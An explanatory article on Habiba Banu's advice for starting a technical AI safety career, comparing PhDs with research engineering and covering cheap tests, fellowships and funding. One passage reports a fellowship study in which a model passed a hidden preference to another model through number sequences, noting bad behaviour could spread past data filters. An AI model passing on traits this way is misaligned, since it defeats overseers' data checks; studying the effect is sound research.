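# Habiba Banu's advice on starting a career in technical AI safety research

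## Who Habiba Banu is and what the advice is based on

Habiba Banu is a charity founder and former careers advisor. From 2020 to 2023 she worked at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that helps people choose careers that do a lot of good. Some of the people she advised wanted to work on making AI systems safe. Banu shared her advice in podcasts and online posts, most of them from 2021 and 2022, when she still published as Habiba Islam.

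Technical AI safety research is research and engineering meant to stop AI systems from behaving dangerously. Policy work has the same goal but uses laws, standards and company rules. Most technical safety teams work in machine learning, where programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A research scientist on such a team, who often has a PhD, chooses the research questions and leads the work on them. A research engineer builds and runs the software and the experiments. For example, if a team wants to know whether a chatbot breaks its rules more often after a certain kind of training, the scientist decides what evidence would answer the question, and the engineer writes, runs and debugs the training code. Many people do some of both jobs.

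### Banu's career

None of Banu's jobs was technical. She studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, qualified as a barrister and worked as a management consultant for government and non-profit clients, according to *Habiba Banu*, a short biography from Giving What We Can, a charity of which she is a trustee. In a two-part podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, she said she spent four years consulting at PwC. She then became senior administrator of two Oxford research centres, the Global Priorities Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. Philosophers and economists at the first study how to do the most good, and researchers at the second studied large-scale risks to humanity, including AI.

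Banu moved to 80,000 Hours in 2020. The *80,000 Hours Annual Review* (Todd, 2021) lists getting her started among the organisation's aims for that year. She left in 2023 to co-found Spiro, a charity that screens families for tuberculosis and gives preventive medicine, mainly to children. She and her co-founder, Heston, mentioned her change of surname in the post that launched the charity.

She never tried research either. In the second part of the 80,000 Hours interview, Banu said that her degree was assessed entirely by exams, with no dissertation, and that she never considered graduate school. In hindsight, she thought a research internship during the holidays would have been worthwhile. After four years in consulting, she had trained herself to like fast-paced work, and an academic career looked even less likely.

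Banu compares a PhD with an engineering job but has done neither. Her knowledge of them comes from talking to people, in more than 800 advising calls by her own count. She also saw a little of hiring from the employer's side. Organisations with an important role to fill would ask 80,000 Hours for names, and Banu would go through its contacts, draw up a shortlist and sometimes write to the people on it to urge them to apply.

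An advisor learns a lot from calls like these about what people are planning, but less about how the plans turn out. Careers change slowly, and Banu said in the interview that she expected to hear of more changes in the coming years than she had so far, but she left for another field less than two years later.

### How an advising call worked

80,000 Hours is named after the approximate number of hours in a working life. The organisation grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to help others as much as possible. It runs a website, a podcast and a job board alongside the free advising. In Banu's time, the advisors knew most about careers that reduce existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The organisation has since narrowed its focus, shifting in early 2025 towards helping people work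 on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can (80,000 Hours, 2025).

Banu joined the service when it was small and helped it grow. The team held 284 calls in 2020, 831 in 2021 and 1,423 in 2022, by 80,000 Hours' own count. Banu had done about 390 of the 2021 calls when she gave the interview that autumn, which suggests she handled nearly half of the year's total. She worked in rounds, with some weeks full of calls and others without any.

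Anyone could apply for a call. According to the forum post *80,000 Hours wants to talk to more people than ever* (Banu, 2021), about half of applicants got one in December 2021, and staff read each application to judge whether they could help. The odds were much lower in 2024, with 9,444 applications and 1,317 calls.

Before the call, the advisee answered written questions about what they meant by "positive impact" and how they ranked the world's problems. Banu booked thirty minutes but kept a full hour free. She first asked whether the advisee minded spending a while on the big picture, because many people arrived wanting to know only their next step. They then discussed cause prioritisation, which means comparing the world's problems to decide which to work on. In the months before the 80,000 Hours interview, Banu had been spending more of the call on this because she thought people tended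 to start from whatever skill they used last and look for jobs that needed it, and so never considered work on problems they might think more important.

Banu would then describe what different paths involved, suggest some the advisee had not thought of and help narrow the list. Some advisees already had a good plan and wanted someone to look for flaws in it. The call ended with next steps, such as a job to apply for, a source of funding or something to read, and Banu kept in touch over the following months.

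She also introduced advisees to people in the field they were considering, and she thought these connections often lasted long after the call. Luca, one of the two hosts who later interviewed her on the podcast Hear This Idea, had been an advisee in July 2020, while weighing options from academic research to running for office. In the episode, *Habiba Islam on Planning a High-Impact Career and Ambitious Altruism*, Luca warmly recalled a month of almost weekly conversations with people Banu had found, each willing to give up an hour. One of her two interviewers therefore already thought well of her advice.

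### The public sources

Banu's public advice consists of a few hours of audio and some short posts. The Hear This Idea interview dates from February 2022. Banu and her colleague Michelle Hutchinson gave the longer interview together. 80,000 Hours released the first part on 9 March 2022 as *Michelle Hutchinson & Habiba Islam on balancing competing priorities* (2022), and the second part went out on a sister podcast. The interview was probably recorded in October 2021, because the host, Rob Wiblin, mentions having seen the James Bond film at the cinema a week earlier, and *No Time to Die* opened in Britain at the end of September 2021.

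Posts under the name Habiba on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, include the 14 December 2021 post about applying for advice and an 18 March 2022 post that pointed readers to the podcasts. Banu also recorded an audio version of Benjamin Todd's article on ambition, but the arguments are his.

Very little of Banu's advice is about technical AI safety. She addressed it directly only twice in the 80,000 Hours interview, which lasted more than two and a half hours. In one short answer she recommended research engineering to software engineers, and she also told the story of a graduate who tried several paths before taking a job at the AI company Anthropic. On Hear This Idea, she mentioned AI safety only in passing, for instance as a field where a junior job might both provide experience and do immediate good. The rest is general career advice, which she gave equally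 to people heading for government or charity work. It may well apply to AI safety, but she did not explain how.

The advice also reflects the AI forecasts of its time. Banu sometimes surprised advisees with a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose median date for transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) was 2050. By 2025, 80,000 Hours had published an argument that AGI could arrive by 2030.

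### Evidence on whether advising works

Wiblin asked both advisors the question in the second part of the 80,000 Hours interview. Banu gave figures but expressed a fair amount of doubt about them.

The most favorable figure came from a feedback form that advisees received after their call, on which 70% rated the call's usefulness at six or seven out of seven. Hutchinson added that the advisors thought about 80% of calls were probably worth having. Advisees' ratings have since held steady, averaging between 5.88 and 6.03 each year from 2020 to 2024, even as the number of calls multiplied. People evidently like the calls, but someone can feel much better about a plan after a call and still do what they would have done without it.

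The team had advised a little over 800 people, and 175 of them filled in a user survey. About half of the respondents said that advising had been important to their taking a job or changing career. When asked which 80,000 Hours service had mattered most for the change, 26% chose advising, while others chose services such as the website or podcast. Banu also read the written comments and sorted them by tone. About half of the respondents had either written something positive about their call or ticked the box marking it as important, while 37% did not mention the call.

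Banu warned against concluding that advising matters to half of all advisees. People whose careers 80,000 Hours has changed are more likely to fill in its survey than people who ignored the advice (selection bias). Half of 175 is about 88 people. If advising made no difference to anyone who didn't respond, those 88 would be about 11% of everyone advised, and the group that put advising first would be under 6%. The true share is presumably between 11% and 50%.

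The survey is also of limited use for judging Banu in particular. She said in the autumn of 2021 that it took place "last year", meaning 2020, the year she joined. The whole team held only 284 calls that year, so most of those 800 people must have spoken to someone other than Banu.

The organisation also tried to express the benefit as a single number, measured in "discounted impact-adjusted peak years" (DIPYs). One DIPY is a year of high-quality work on an important problem by a person at their most productive, with work further in the future counting for less. Staff scaled the unit to roughly equal a year of their own work, so an advisor has to produce more than one DIPY a year to justify the job. The best estimate was between four and five.

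Banu explained how one advisor could add four years of other people's work in a year. Occasionally a call sends somebody in a completely new direction, but she thought this was rare, since the capable and altruistic people who apply would mostly have come across the same ideas without 80,000 Hours. More often a call speeds things up, and the advisee might reach an important job four or five years sooner. A few such cases would be enough to add up to four years, even if most of the year's calls changed nothing.

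Banu said the estimate could be off by a factor of ten, so the true figure could be as low as 0.4 or as high as 50. At the low end, the advisors would have done more good by spending their time on something else. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of whether the service is worth their time, and Banu said the team tried not to rely on it. She said only that advising was perhaps competitive with the podcast and perhaps not quite as valuable as the website.

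Much of the uncertainty comes from deciding how much credit 80,000 Hours should take. In the longer case studies, people often said there was a 90% chance that they would be doing something else without 80,000 Hours. Staff typically lowered that to about 30%. This was reasonable, since people want to please an organisation that helped them and it is hard to picture other routes to the same job. But the 30% is also a judgement, made by people with a stake in the answer.

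The accounting is harder still because career changes can go unnoticed for years. In 2020 the team discovered a batch from 2017 that it hadn't known about. Hutchinson explained in *How do you decide who to advise?* that the annual impact survey drew more than 1,000 answers, too many to pursue, so staff kept up for years only with cases where their influence had seemed particularly large. That is a reasonable use of staff time, but it means the successes are much better documented than the disappointments.

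These figures can't show how many career changes the calls caused, because none of them comes with a comparison group of similar people who did not get a call. People apply for careers advice when they are already thinking of changing career, and many of them will change it whatever an advisor says. Comparing them with the applicants 80,000 Hours turned down would not help much, because staff chose the people who were easier to help. A fair test would choose at random which of a group of equally promising applicants got calls.

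Even a good result from such a test would apply only to the calls as a whole. Banu gave no separate figures for people who wanted to work on AI safety, and nobody checked whether people who followed a particular suggestion, such as choosing research engineering over a PhD, did better than those who ignored it.

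## A software engineer choosing between a PhD and research engineering

Banu gave her most direct advice on technical AI safety in the 80,000 Hours interview, when Wiblin asked which gaps in the effective altruism movement she was excited to fill. She said that many new AI safety projects had started that year and often needed solid engineers. She thought people had not realised how much good an engineer could do on such a team. Software engineers who cared about AI safety often thought of moving into research and assumed they would need a PhD first. Banu suggested that they consider machine learning research engineering instead.

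Banu's answer takes less than a minute to read, and she does not seem to have discussed the question publicly again under either surname. She did not name the projects, though later in the interview she called Anthropic one of the most exciting new ones. She also did not say how long each route takes or what it costs, so most of the comparison has to come from other sources.

A new project might lack people to build and run its experiments. For example, Redwood Research, a non-profit founded in 2021, tried in its first big project to make language models follow certain rules in their output with very high reliability. To test this, somebody has to collect examples, train models many times, store the results so that runs can be compared, and work out why one run did worse than another. A small group with good ideas but nobody to do this work will get few results.

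An experienced software engineer has already done work similar to research engineering on other kinds of program. They can find faults in a large body of code, write tests and build tools that colleagues can use without help. A PhD mostly trains different skills. According to 80,000 Hours' career review *AI safety technical research*, its main benefit is probably practice in setting and carrying out your own research agenda. Banu made a similar point when she said that research was quite a different skill set from software engineering.

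The engineers Banu had in mind had already chosen to work on AI safety, so it makes sense for them to use a skill they already have. This seems compatible with her advice on calls, where she discouraged people from starting with their most recent skill and looking for jobs that needed it. Her argument shows that engineering is the easier job for them to enter. Whether it is also the more useful one depends on how short of engineers the teams are, and Banu gave no figures for that.

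### The engineering route

Suppose Tom has spent five years writing booking software for an airline in San Francisco. He is good at his job but has never trained a machine learning model. According to the review, a strong software engineer could apply for some safety posts straight away, and machine learning experience helps but isn't always essential. But many posts require it, so Tom starts studying in the evenings.

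Tom needs some maths first. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, consists of layers of adjustable numbers. Each layer multiplies its input by its numbers and passes the result to the next, and linear algebra is the maths of doing this with long lists of numbers at once. During training, the program compares the network's answer with the right one and uses calculus to work out how to adjust each number to reduce the error. Statistics helps Tom tell a real improvement from luck. The review's author considers maths much less important than programming and practical machine learning, so Tom can stop studying maths once he understands what the training code does.

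He would then learn PyTorch, a common Python package for building neural networks. The review's author started with a small network that recognised handwritten characters, a popular first exercise. Tom could move on to transformers, the type of network used in chatbots, and to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. He should also read about AI safety. Some engineering jobs require little knowledge of it, but he will need it to judge whether a project is worth joining.

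After that, the most useful exercise is probably to reproduce a published experiment. Google DeepMind's safety team once said, as a rough test for research engineers, that it would probably want to interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. At ten hours a week, 300 hours would take Tom about seven months.

The exercise is a good test because it is so close to the job. When booking software breaks, the program stops or a customer complains. But a mistake in training code may only make the model slightly worse, so Tom has to notice that something is wrong before he can look for the cause. Papers also leave out details that he will have to guess. The review's author recommends getting feedback on the choice of paper before spending more than about 100 hours on it, and putting the finished work online for employers to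 see.

Another test might suit Tom better. A hiring manager at Anthropic said the company would immediately interview anyone who could write a complex new feature for a major machine learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work. Much of that work is ordinary software engineering, so Tom may manage it before he can reproduce a paper.

Even if Tom gets an interview, he is still a long way from a job. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year, but warns that others may need several years to build the skills. Tom might have to take an ordinary machine learning job first. The best places to learn are probably the leading AI companies, where he could speed up the development of the systems he is worried about. People in the field disagree about how harmful that is.

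Once on a safety team, Tom would spend most of his time on code and experiments. He might eventually lead research without a PhD. Some contributors do, and at some large labs the roles of contributor and lead increasingly overlap. He would also be paid well. The median software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area earned $222,000 in 2020, and leading AI companies often pay more than other technology firms.

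### The PhD route

To get into one of the top 20 PhD programmes in machine learning, Tom would probably need something like a workshop paper as first author and a paper at a major conference as third author. (Workshop papers are usually shorter and easier to publish, and the first author has usually done most of the work.) He would also need references from academics, but the people who know his work are at an airline. He might have to spend a year or two as a research assistant to get the papers and references, and those posts are competitive too.

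The PhD itself takes four to six years. If Tom became a research assistant in 2027, he would finish between 2032 and 2035. Living on $45,000 a year for five years instead of earning $222,000 a year would cost him almost $900,000 before tax.

His days would also be different. He would read papers, look for an unanswered question, design experiments and write up the results, often working alone for long periods with little feedback. Some people thrive on this, but many find it isolating and frustrating. Much depends on the supervisor, whose quality is hard to judge from outside, so Tom should ask current and former students frank questions before accepting a place.

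He would need a PhD to become a professor. It would also improve his chances of getting a research scientist post, although not all of those require a doctorate. He could still become a research engineer after a PhD, but he would start that job years later than he needed to.

### When a PhD is the better choice

The career review makes a stronger case for the PhD than Banu did. 80,000 Hours thinks that people who lead research probably do more good in general than people who contribute to it, and the vast majority of leads have a PhD. It's plausible that leads do more good, because a team of excellent engineers can waste a year on an experiment that could not have answered the question. If Tom keeps having ideas about what to test and enjoys working them out alone, he may be better suited to a PhD than his CV suggests.

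A PhD also makes more sense for theoretical work, which Banu's answer did not cover. Theoretical safety researchers often prove theorems or develop mathematical descriptions of how future AI systems might behave. They write less software, so Tom's five years of experience would count for less. There are few jobs, and many of the people in them have a PhD in maths or theoretical computer science. But a PhD isn't always necessary. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research, said in 2023 that it was open to hiring people with no research background. It looked for creativity, experience with algorithms or proofs, broad mathematical knowledge and a lot of prior thought about how to make AI systems do what people want.

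A PhD student can also do useful safety research before graduating, and can leave if something more urgent comes up, so 80,000 Hours advises people to give more weight to how well a particular PhD suits them than to how soon powerful AI will arrive. That advice is now dated. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours listed no update to the review since 2024, and the text treats transformative AI as plausible by the end of the 2030s. If it arrives around 2030, Tom will still be a student. Personal fit would have to make a very large difference to outweigh that, especially for someone who needs a year or two to get into a program.

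Banu regrets never having tried research when she had libraries and professors within reach. A dissertation or a holiday internship would have been enough to find out whether she liked it, so her regret isn't necessarily an argument for the PhD. Tom may have grown used to fast-paced work, as Banu did in consulting, but reproducing one paper in the evenings would give him some idea of whether he can stand the slower pace of research.

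### Paying for the change

Tom may need money even if he skips the PhD, for instance to study full time for a few months. Banu encouraged people to apply for funding and not let the cost of retraining stop them. Her example was Sophie, whom Hutchinson had advised and who had long planned to be a surgeon but switched to preventing pandemics. Banu thought an early-career grant from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had been pivotal. In the second part of the 80,000 Hours interview, she also mentioned Open Philanthropy's new scholarships for undergraduates at some British and American universities.

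Neither scheme would help Tom, who is not an undergraduate and does not work on pandemics. But the funder, called Coefficient Giving since November 2025, offers career transition grants, which are much closer to what he needs.

Banu gave this advice at an unusually good time for funding. The interview includes warm praise for Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who planned to give away nearly all his fortune along effective altruist lines. His company, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and 80,000 Hours added a note to the transcript saying it no longer endorsed him as an example. Tom should therefore apply for a grant before he resigns from the airline. A grant could also help him find a research post, because professors get a lot of emails from strangers and may be more willing to take on someone whose salary they don't have to pay.

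### How AI coding changes the choice

When Banu gave her advice, research engineers wrote most of their code by hand. Many now delegate much of it to coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures this shift within the company. Agents completed an estimated 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

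Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference. Inference code, which runs a finished model for its users, has to be fast and reliable. Tom has spent five years making software that way, so for now agents are weakest at work close to what he does well. A beginner who hoped to start by monitoring training runs is in a worse position.

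Agents are also weak at deciding what to investigate. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that even the most advanced agents perform poorly when research has no fixed goal, and people interviewed at OpenAI complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". PhD students spend years practising this judgement, so AI progress since 2021 has strengthened the case for research training. But it has also made slow training riskier. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas, and Tom would not finish his PhD until at least 2032. He could start developing judgement much sooner on a team that runs many experiments.

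The engineer's working day has changed too. In October, each OpenAI researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had daily peaks that averaged at least four agents at once. Someone has to divide up the work, review the results and decide whether to trust them. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a similar change in academic science, where much of the effort moved from writing code to verifying results. Tom's experience of testing other people's code would be valuable here, but he still needs to study machine learning, even if an agent writes most of his training code, because he can't check results he doesn't understand. Some employers and training programmes also still set coding tests that he would have to pass without AI help.

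There is still demand for people like him. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, tells software engineers that they can contribute without deep machine learning expertise, for example by taking an experiment that works on 1,000 examples and running it efficiently on millions. BlueDot wrote this for its own graduates, whom it wants to encourage, so job advertisements are better evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute recently advertised for a *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* with Python experience to build research infrastructure.

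But safety teams' biggest shortage is probably no longer engineers. According to the 80,000 Hours review, jobs are hard to get because there are too few managers, so a team can have money and good applicants but nobody with time to supervise new hires. Agents have also greatly reduced the labour needed for some engineering work. In a survey of 101 people for the OpenAI report, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. A hypothetical answer from a large AI company is weak evidence about small safety non-profits, but those non-profits can use agents too.

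Tom should still follow Banu's advice, mainly because he can apply for engineering jobs within months and the PhD would take him until the 2030s. The advice is less convincing for a new graduate who programs no better than an AI agent. That person would need to offer a team something else, such as good judgement about which results to trust.

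## A graduate trying several paths before choosing one

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Banu also described Neel, an advisee who tried several kinds of work before taking his first main job. He did a research engineering internship at DeepMind, internships at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute, and one at the trading firm Jane Street, she said, and then joined Anthropic. She gave only his first name, but Neel Nanda's *About Me* lists the same internships and the same job. Nanda now runs a Google DeepMind team working on mechanistic interpretability, which means reverse-engineering what a neural network has learned.

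Banu described all of this as exploration after graduation, but Nanda did his trading internships earlier, during the summers of his maths degree at Cambridge. He had enjoyed them, and his other obvious option was a master's. According to 80,000 Hours, he had also read about AI risk for years without knowing whether he wanted to work on it. The 80,000 Hours team introduced him to AI safety researchers, and after graduating in 2020 he spent a year on the three AI safety internships.

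Banu's own call with Nanda was a follow-up, held while he was deciding between particular internships. She said she had mostly helped him debug his plan, without offering any great insight. After the call, he thought he had more flexibility than he had assumed, because he could move some of the dates and might create other openings by writing to people he knew. Someone with two offers for the same summer, for example, can take both if one employer will wait until autumn.

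Nanda had also started a document comparing his options. Banu recommended this to anyone choosing between two paths: write down the considerations, rank them by importance, and ask people you trust for comments. The ranking is hard to get right. Nanda now thinks joining Anthropic was a great decision made for the wrong reasons. He gave too little weight to having an excellent mentor, the researcher Chris Olah, and to his own excitement about interpretability. He worried too much about whether he would stay in that field, when switching turned out not to be very difficult. He left Anthropic after a few months, did independent research and joined DeepMind in 2022. Writing a list doesn't correct mistakes like these, but a friend who reads it can question the ranking.

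Nanda is a favourable example, because Wiblin had asked the advisors to describe career changes they were especially pleased about. Few graduates could get all of those internships.

### The ladder of cheap tests

Banu recommended a less demanding version of the same approach, which she called a ladder of cheap tests. As she explained on Hear This Idea, you read about a kind of work, talk to people who do it, try something that takes a couple of weeks, then something that takes a few months, such as an internship, and finally try for a job. Each step takes more effort than the last and gives you more information about whether the work suits you.

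She suggested using an "energy audit" to decide which paths to test. You look back over the past month and note which activities energised you or made you lose track of time. You can also ask people who know you well what you are good at. If a student's best afternoon of the month was spent finding a bug, they have some reason to try research engineering.

Banu warned that people can easily misjudge why they enjoyed or disliked a job. They may have loved an internship because of the colleagues or the city, or hated one because they were lonely during a pandemic. Nanda's year guarded against this fairly well because he worked on AI safety in three places with different approaches. If he had liked only one of them, it would have been harder to tell whether he liked the research or the workplace.

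She also thought new graduates worried too much about motivation. Some advisees accepted the arguments for protecting future generations but doubted that such an abstract aim would motivate them day to day. Banu replied that most jobs have deadlines, projects and colleagues, and that people can care a lot about ordinary work. She had wanted to do well by her consulting clients even though the work was unrelated to her moral views. So a lack of excitement while reading about AI risk is a weak reason to give up on the field.

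The ladder might look like this for Anna, a recent maths graduate who can program a little. Banu gave only the order and rough length of the steps, so the other details are invented for illustration.

| Step | What Anna does | Time | Cost | When she stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Takes a free introductory course and reads a few recent papers | 40 hours | None | She finishes without finding a question she wants answered |
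| Talk | Calls five people who do the work, including one who quit | 10 hours | None | Most of them describe a normal week that she would hate |
| Two weeks | Repeats a small part of a published experiment and posts the result online | 80 hours | Living costs and perhaps $50 of computing | She has to force herself to continue on most days, even after getting help |
| Three months | Does an internship or fellowship | 480 hours, plus 20 to apply | The pay she could have earned elsewhere, minus any stipend | She doesn't want to start another project, or her supervisor advises against it |
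| Job | Works on a safety team | One year, then a review | Possibly lower pay than in trading | She would not take the same job again |

The 20 hours for applications is realistic. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, including 13 hours on applications to particular mentors.

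Taking the steps in this order saves a lot of time. If Anna has an even chance of stopping after each one, testing a path through the end of an internship would take her 40 + 10/2 + 80/4 + 500/8 hours on average, or about 128. Starting with the internship would take 500 hours, so she could investigate nearly four paths in the time she would otherwise spend on one.

But the early steps can also mislead Anna. If a path that suits her has an 80% chance of passing each of the first three tests, it has only a 51% chance of passing all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). She would wrongly abandon about half of her good options before the internship. She should stop early only if the evidence is strong, and become stricter as the steps take more time. Writing down the stopping rules in advance also helps, because after 80 hours of work she will want to believe the time was well spent.

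### Callard's objection to general advice

In the second part of the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin raised an objection from the philosopher Agnes Callard's essay "Against Advice", which many people had sent him. In his summary, Callard distinguishes instructions, coaching and advice. Instructions work for everyone, like directions to the library. A coach knows one person well and helps them improve. Someone giving advice tries to provide the benefits of coaching through instructions to people they hardly know, and Callard thinks this usually ends in platitudes such as "practise writing every day".

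Banu agreed that the advisors rarely told people which specific steps to take, but she thought the ladder was an exception that she could usefully recommend even in a fairly generic way. One early step she gave as an example was writing a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the area you are exploring.

I find that her reply mostly works.

The ladder rules out some choices for a graduate, such as starting a five-year PhD to find out whether she likes research. By contrast, "find work that suits you" is empty advice because nobody would act differently after hearing it.

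Wiblin also said that general advice is often controversial because people err in both directions, so "explore more" is good advice for some listeners and bad for others. Banu orders the steps in her ladder but gives no rule for when to stop exploring. Her advice therefore helps people who commit too early more than people who can't commit at all, who may keep reading and arranging calls for years.

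### Exploring and specialising

Banu advised students to spend a few years trying different things before becoming expert in one. She also argued for specialising early, which seems to conflict with that advice.

On Hear This Idea, Banu said people should focus first on exploring, then on building career capital, and then on using it to do good, while doing a little of each at every stage. She thought her own consulting job had given her very broad skills and that others could do better by building skills for a particular area, such as the economics of AI. For Anna, a year spent building tools to test language models would be more targeted than a year in consulting. Banu made an exception for outstanding early jobs. A graduate who is the best person for a junior post at an AI safety company can do good and gain experience at the same time, and needn't explore first.

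The case for specialising early is that some expertise takes a very long time to acquire. Banu's example was professors of biosecurity policy, who need credentials and connections as well as knowledge. If everyone keeps their options open, nobody will be ready when such people are needed. She suggested that people who want to do good should think of themselves as a group with a portfolio. Each person can then specialise, and the group will do well even if some choices turn out badly.

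Trying several paths conflicts with mastering a field that takes decades to learn, because each year of exploring delays expertise. Banu suggested doing as much of the exploring as possible at university or in the first few years of work. This is reasonable, but it means "a few years" of exploring is a maximum.

The conflict is much smaller in technical AI safety because the field is young, so few people have a long head start. Nanda spent a year exploring through internships. According to a later interview with 80,000 Hours, after about four years in interpretability he had contributed foundational results and mentored about 50 people. The year of exploring clearly didn't hold him back, though one very successful researcher's experience doesn't prove that it wouldn't hold back others.

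The portfolio argument has two weaknesses. A portfolio spreads the group's risk, but someone who picks the wrong specialism still has to find another job. Banu hoped that people would feel valued for making a reasonable choice even if it failed, but feeling valued doesn't provide an income. The group also needs people to choose different things, and nobody assigns the roles. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of posts on hiring, describes plenty of fellowships for researchers but few programmes for generalists, although organisations struggle to fill senior operations posts. Anna should find out what other graduates are choosing before she picks a specialism for the sake of the portfolio.

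### Shorter AI timelines

Banu gave this advice while citing a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. A graduate who heard it in 2022 could explore for three years, build skills for five and still have 20 years to use those skills before then.

80,000 Hours now plans for much less time. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), its co-founder Benjamin Todd cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who estimated a 60% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. This is an earlier milestone than transformative AI, so the two dates are not directly comparable. But Todd thinks automated research might produce five years of AI progress in one, and transformative AI could follow soon after.

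If Anna starts in January 2027, the first three steps of her ladder will take a little over three weeks of full-time work. With a place on a summer fellowship, she could finish the fourth by September, more than a year before the end of 2028. If she explores for three years, she will finish in 2030. The ladder therefore still works quite well on shorter timelines, but spending years exploring or a decade building career capital does not.

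Todd doesn't think everyone should bet on the shortest timeline. He described scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and said people should consider their career stage as well as the urgency. A senior official can do a lot immediately, while Anna would have more influence later, so she has more reason to prepare for a slower scenario too.

His plan for moving into AI risk work within months has much in common with Banu's ladder. It starts with 11 essential readings and a BlueDot course, and continues with choosing a path, talking to people, applying widely and completing a project to show employers. Qureshi's summary also recommends a three-month guide by Matt Beard, an 80,000 Hours advisor. The main difference is that Todd suggests asking people at an organisation what to do over the next three months to become the best candidate for a role, while Banu's tests help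 someone find out whether they want the role. Anna can ask both questions in the same call, but a job offer would not prove that the work suits her.

Three months is also optimistic for technical research. When Todd said that people without a background in AI could move in a couple of months, he was talking about operations, communications and policy. According to *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, learning the skills and finding a job take about a year. Anna could reasonably aim to finish her two-week project and send some applications within three months, but she should have enough money to last longer.

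### Upskilling programmes and employers

Today's programmes make several steps into safety research cheaper than they were for Nanda. BlueDot's AGI strategy course is free and takes 30 hours. ARENA teaches the practical machine learning used in safety research, and its curriculum suits people who want to study alone. The next step up is the MATS fellowship, which runs from 19 January to 10 April in Berkeley and London in winter 2027. Fellows receive $6,400 a month, housing, meals, a mentor and up to $16,000 a month of computing for technical work, and some can extend their research by 6 to 12 months. Applications for the MATS summer programme open on 17 December.

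Anthropic also runs a fellowship. In one project, fellows had a language model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers, and it acquired the same preference, although the numbers had no apparent connection with owls. The effect occurred only when both models came from the same base model. Bad behaviour could spread in the same way, even if the data is carefully filtered.

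Employers generally think well of these programmes. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports the views of 38 leaders of organisations working on AGI. Their recommendations for building skills put BlueDot's courses first, the Talos Fellowship second and MATS third. The list reflects what leaders mentioned, so BlueDot may rank first partly because it is well known. Several said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, enough knowledge of AI to be hired. But they excluded technical research roles, so a course alone would not be enough for Anna. They also strongly encouraged applicants to publish their work, so Anna has good reason to post the result of the two-week project even if it is modest.

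Technical employers want evidence that a new hire can work without much help. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that, because supervisors are scarce, organisations rely heavily on references from researchers they trust who have worked with the applicant. A fellowship can provide such a reference, so potential employers are assessing Anna while she tries out the work. Some interviewees thought three months was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials so that they could assess more people. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also reports a demand for people who can lead work independently. MATS and BlueDot both run programmes for newcomers and benefit if readers think they need one, but this finding does little to promote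 a beginners' course.

It is hard to tell how much the programmes improve anyone's chances. MATS says 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field, but it chose them from a very large pool, and many might have found jobs anyway. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 alumni of several programmes, but only those who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, which people who left the field are probably less likely to do. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* puts the chance of getting a job after BlueDot's course at around 30%, but gives no source.

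Places are also scarce. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, yet 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to complete one in 2026. Those fellows will compete for the limited supervision that employers can offer. Anna can improve her odds by applying to programmes at several levels, since *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* places MATS among the most advanced and lists others for people at earlier stages. She can reuse much of her work because many programmes ask similar questions. Reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each, so a rejection is much weaker evidence about her fit than the opinion of a mentor who has worked with her for three months.

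## Applicants who rule themselves out, and other common mistakes

A woman saw an advert for an operations strategy job at a policy organisation, decided she wasn't qualified and did not apply. Banu had recommended a few people to the hiring manager, including her. The manager wrote to tell her that 80,000 Hours thought she would be a good fit, so she applied. She turned out to be the best candidate and got the job.

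Banu told this story in the 80,000 Hours interview as an example of how much a little encouragement can do. She had noticed something similar on her calls, where advisees sometimes applied for a job they had already seen and passed over, just because an advisor told them to.

The job wasn't technical, and its nearest equivalent in technical AI safety would be running operations for a research team. Engineers can judge themselves slightly more easily, because they can try a concrete test such as reproducing a published paper, while "operations strategy" could mean almost anything.

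The case shows that a capable person can underestimate her chances badly enough to miss a job she would have won, and that one email can correct the mistake. It doesn't show how often this happens, since Banu described only the person who was hired. Besides boosting her confidence, the email told her that the manager was already interested, which someone who hears "apply anyway" on a podcast can't assume. If she hadn't applied, the organisation would presumably have hired its second choice, so the benefit of the email was the difference between the two candidates.

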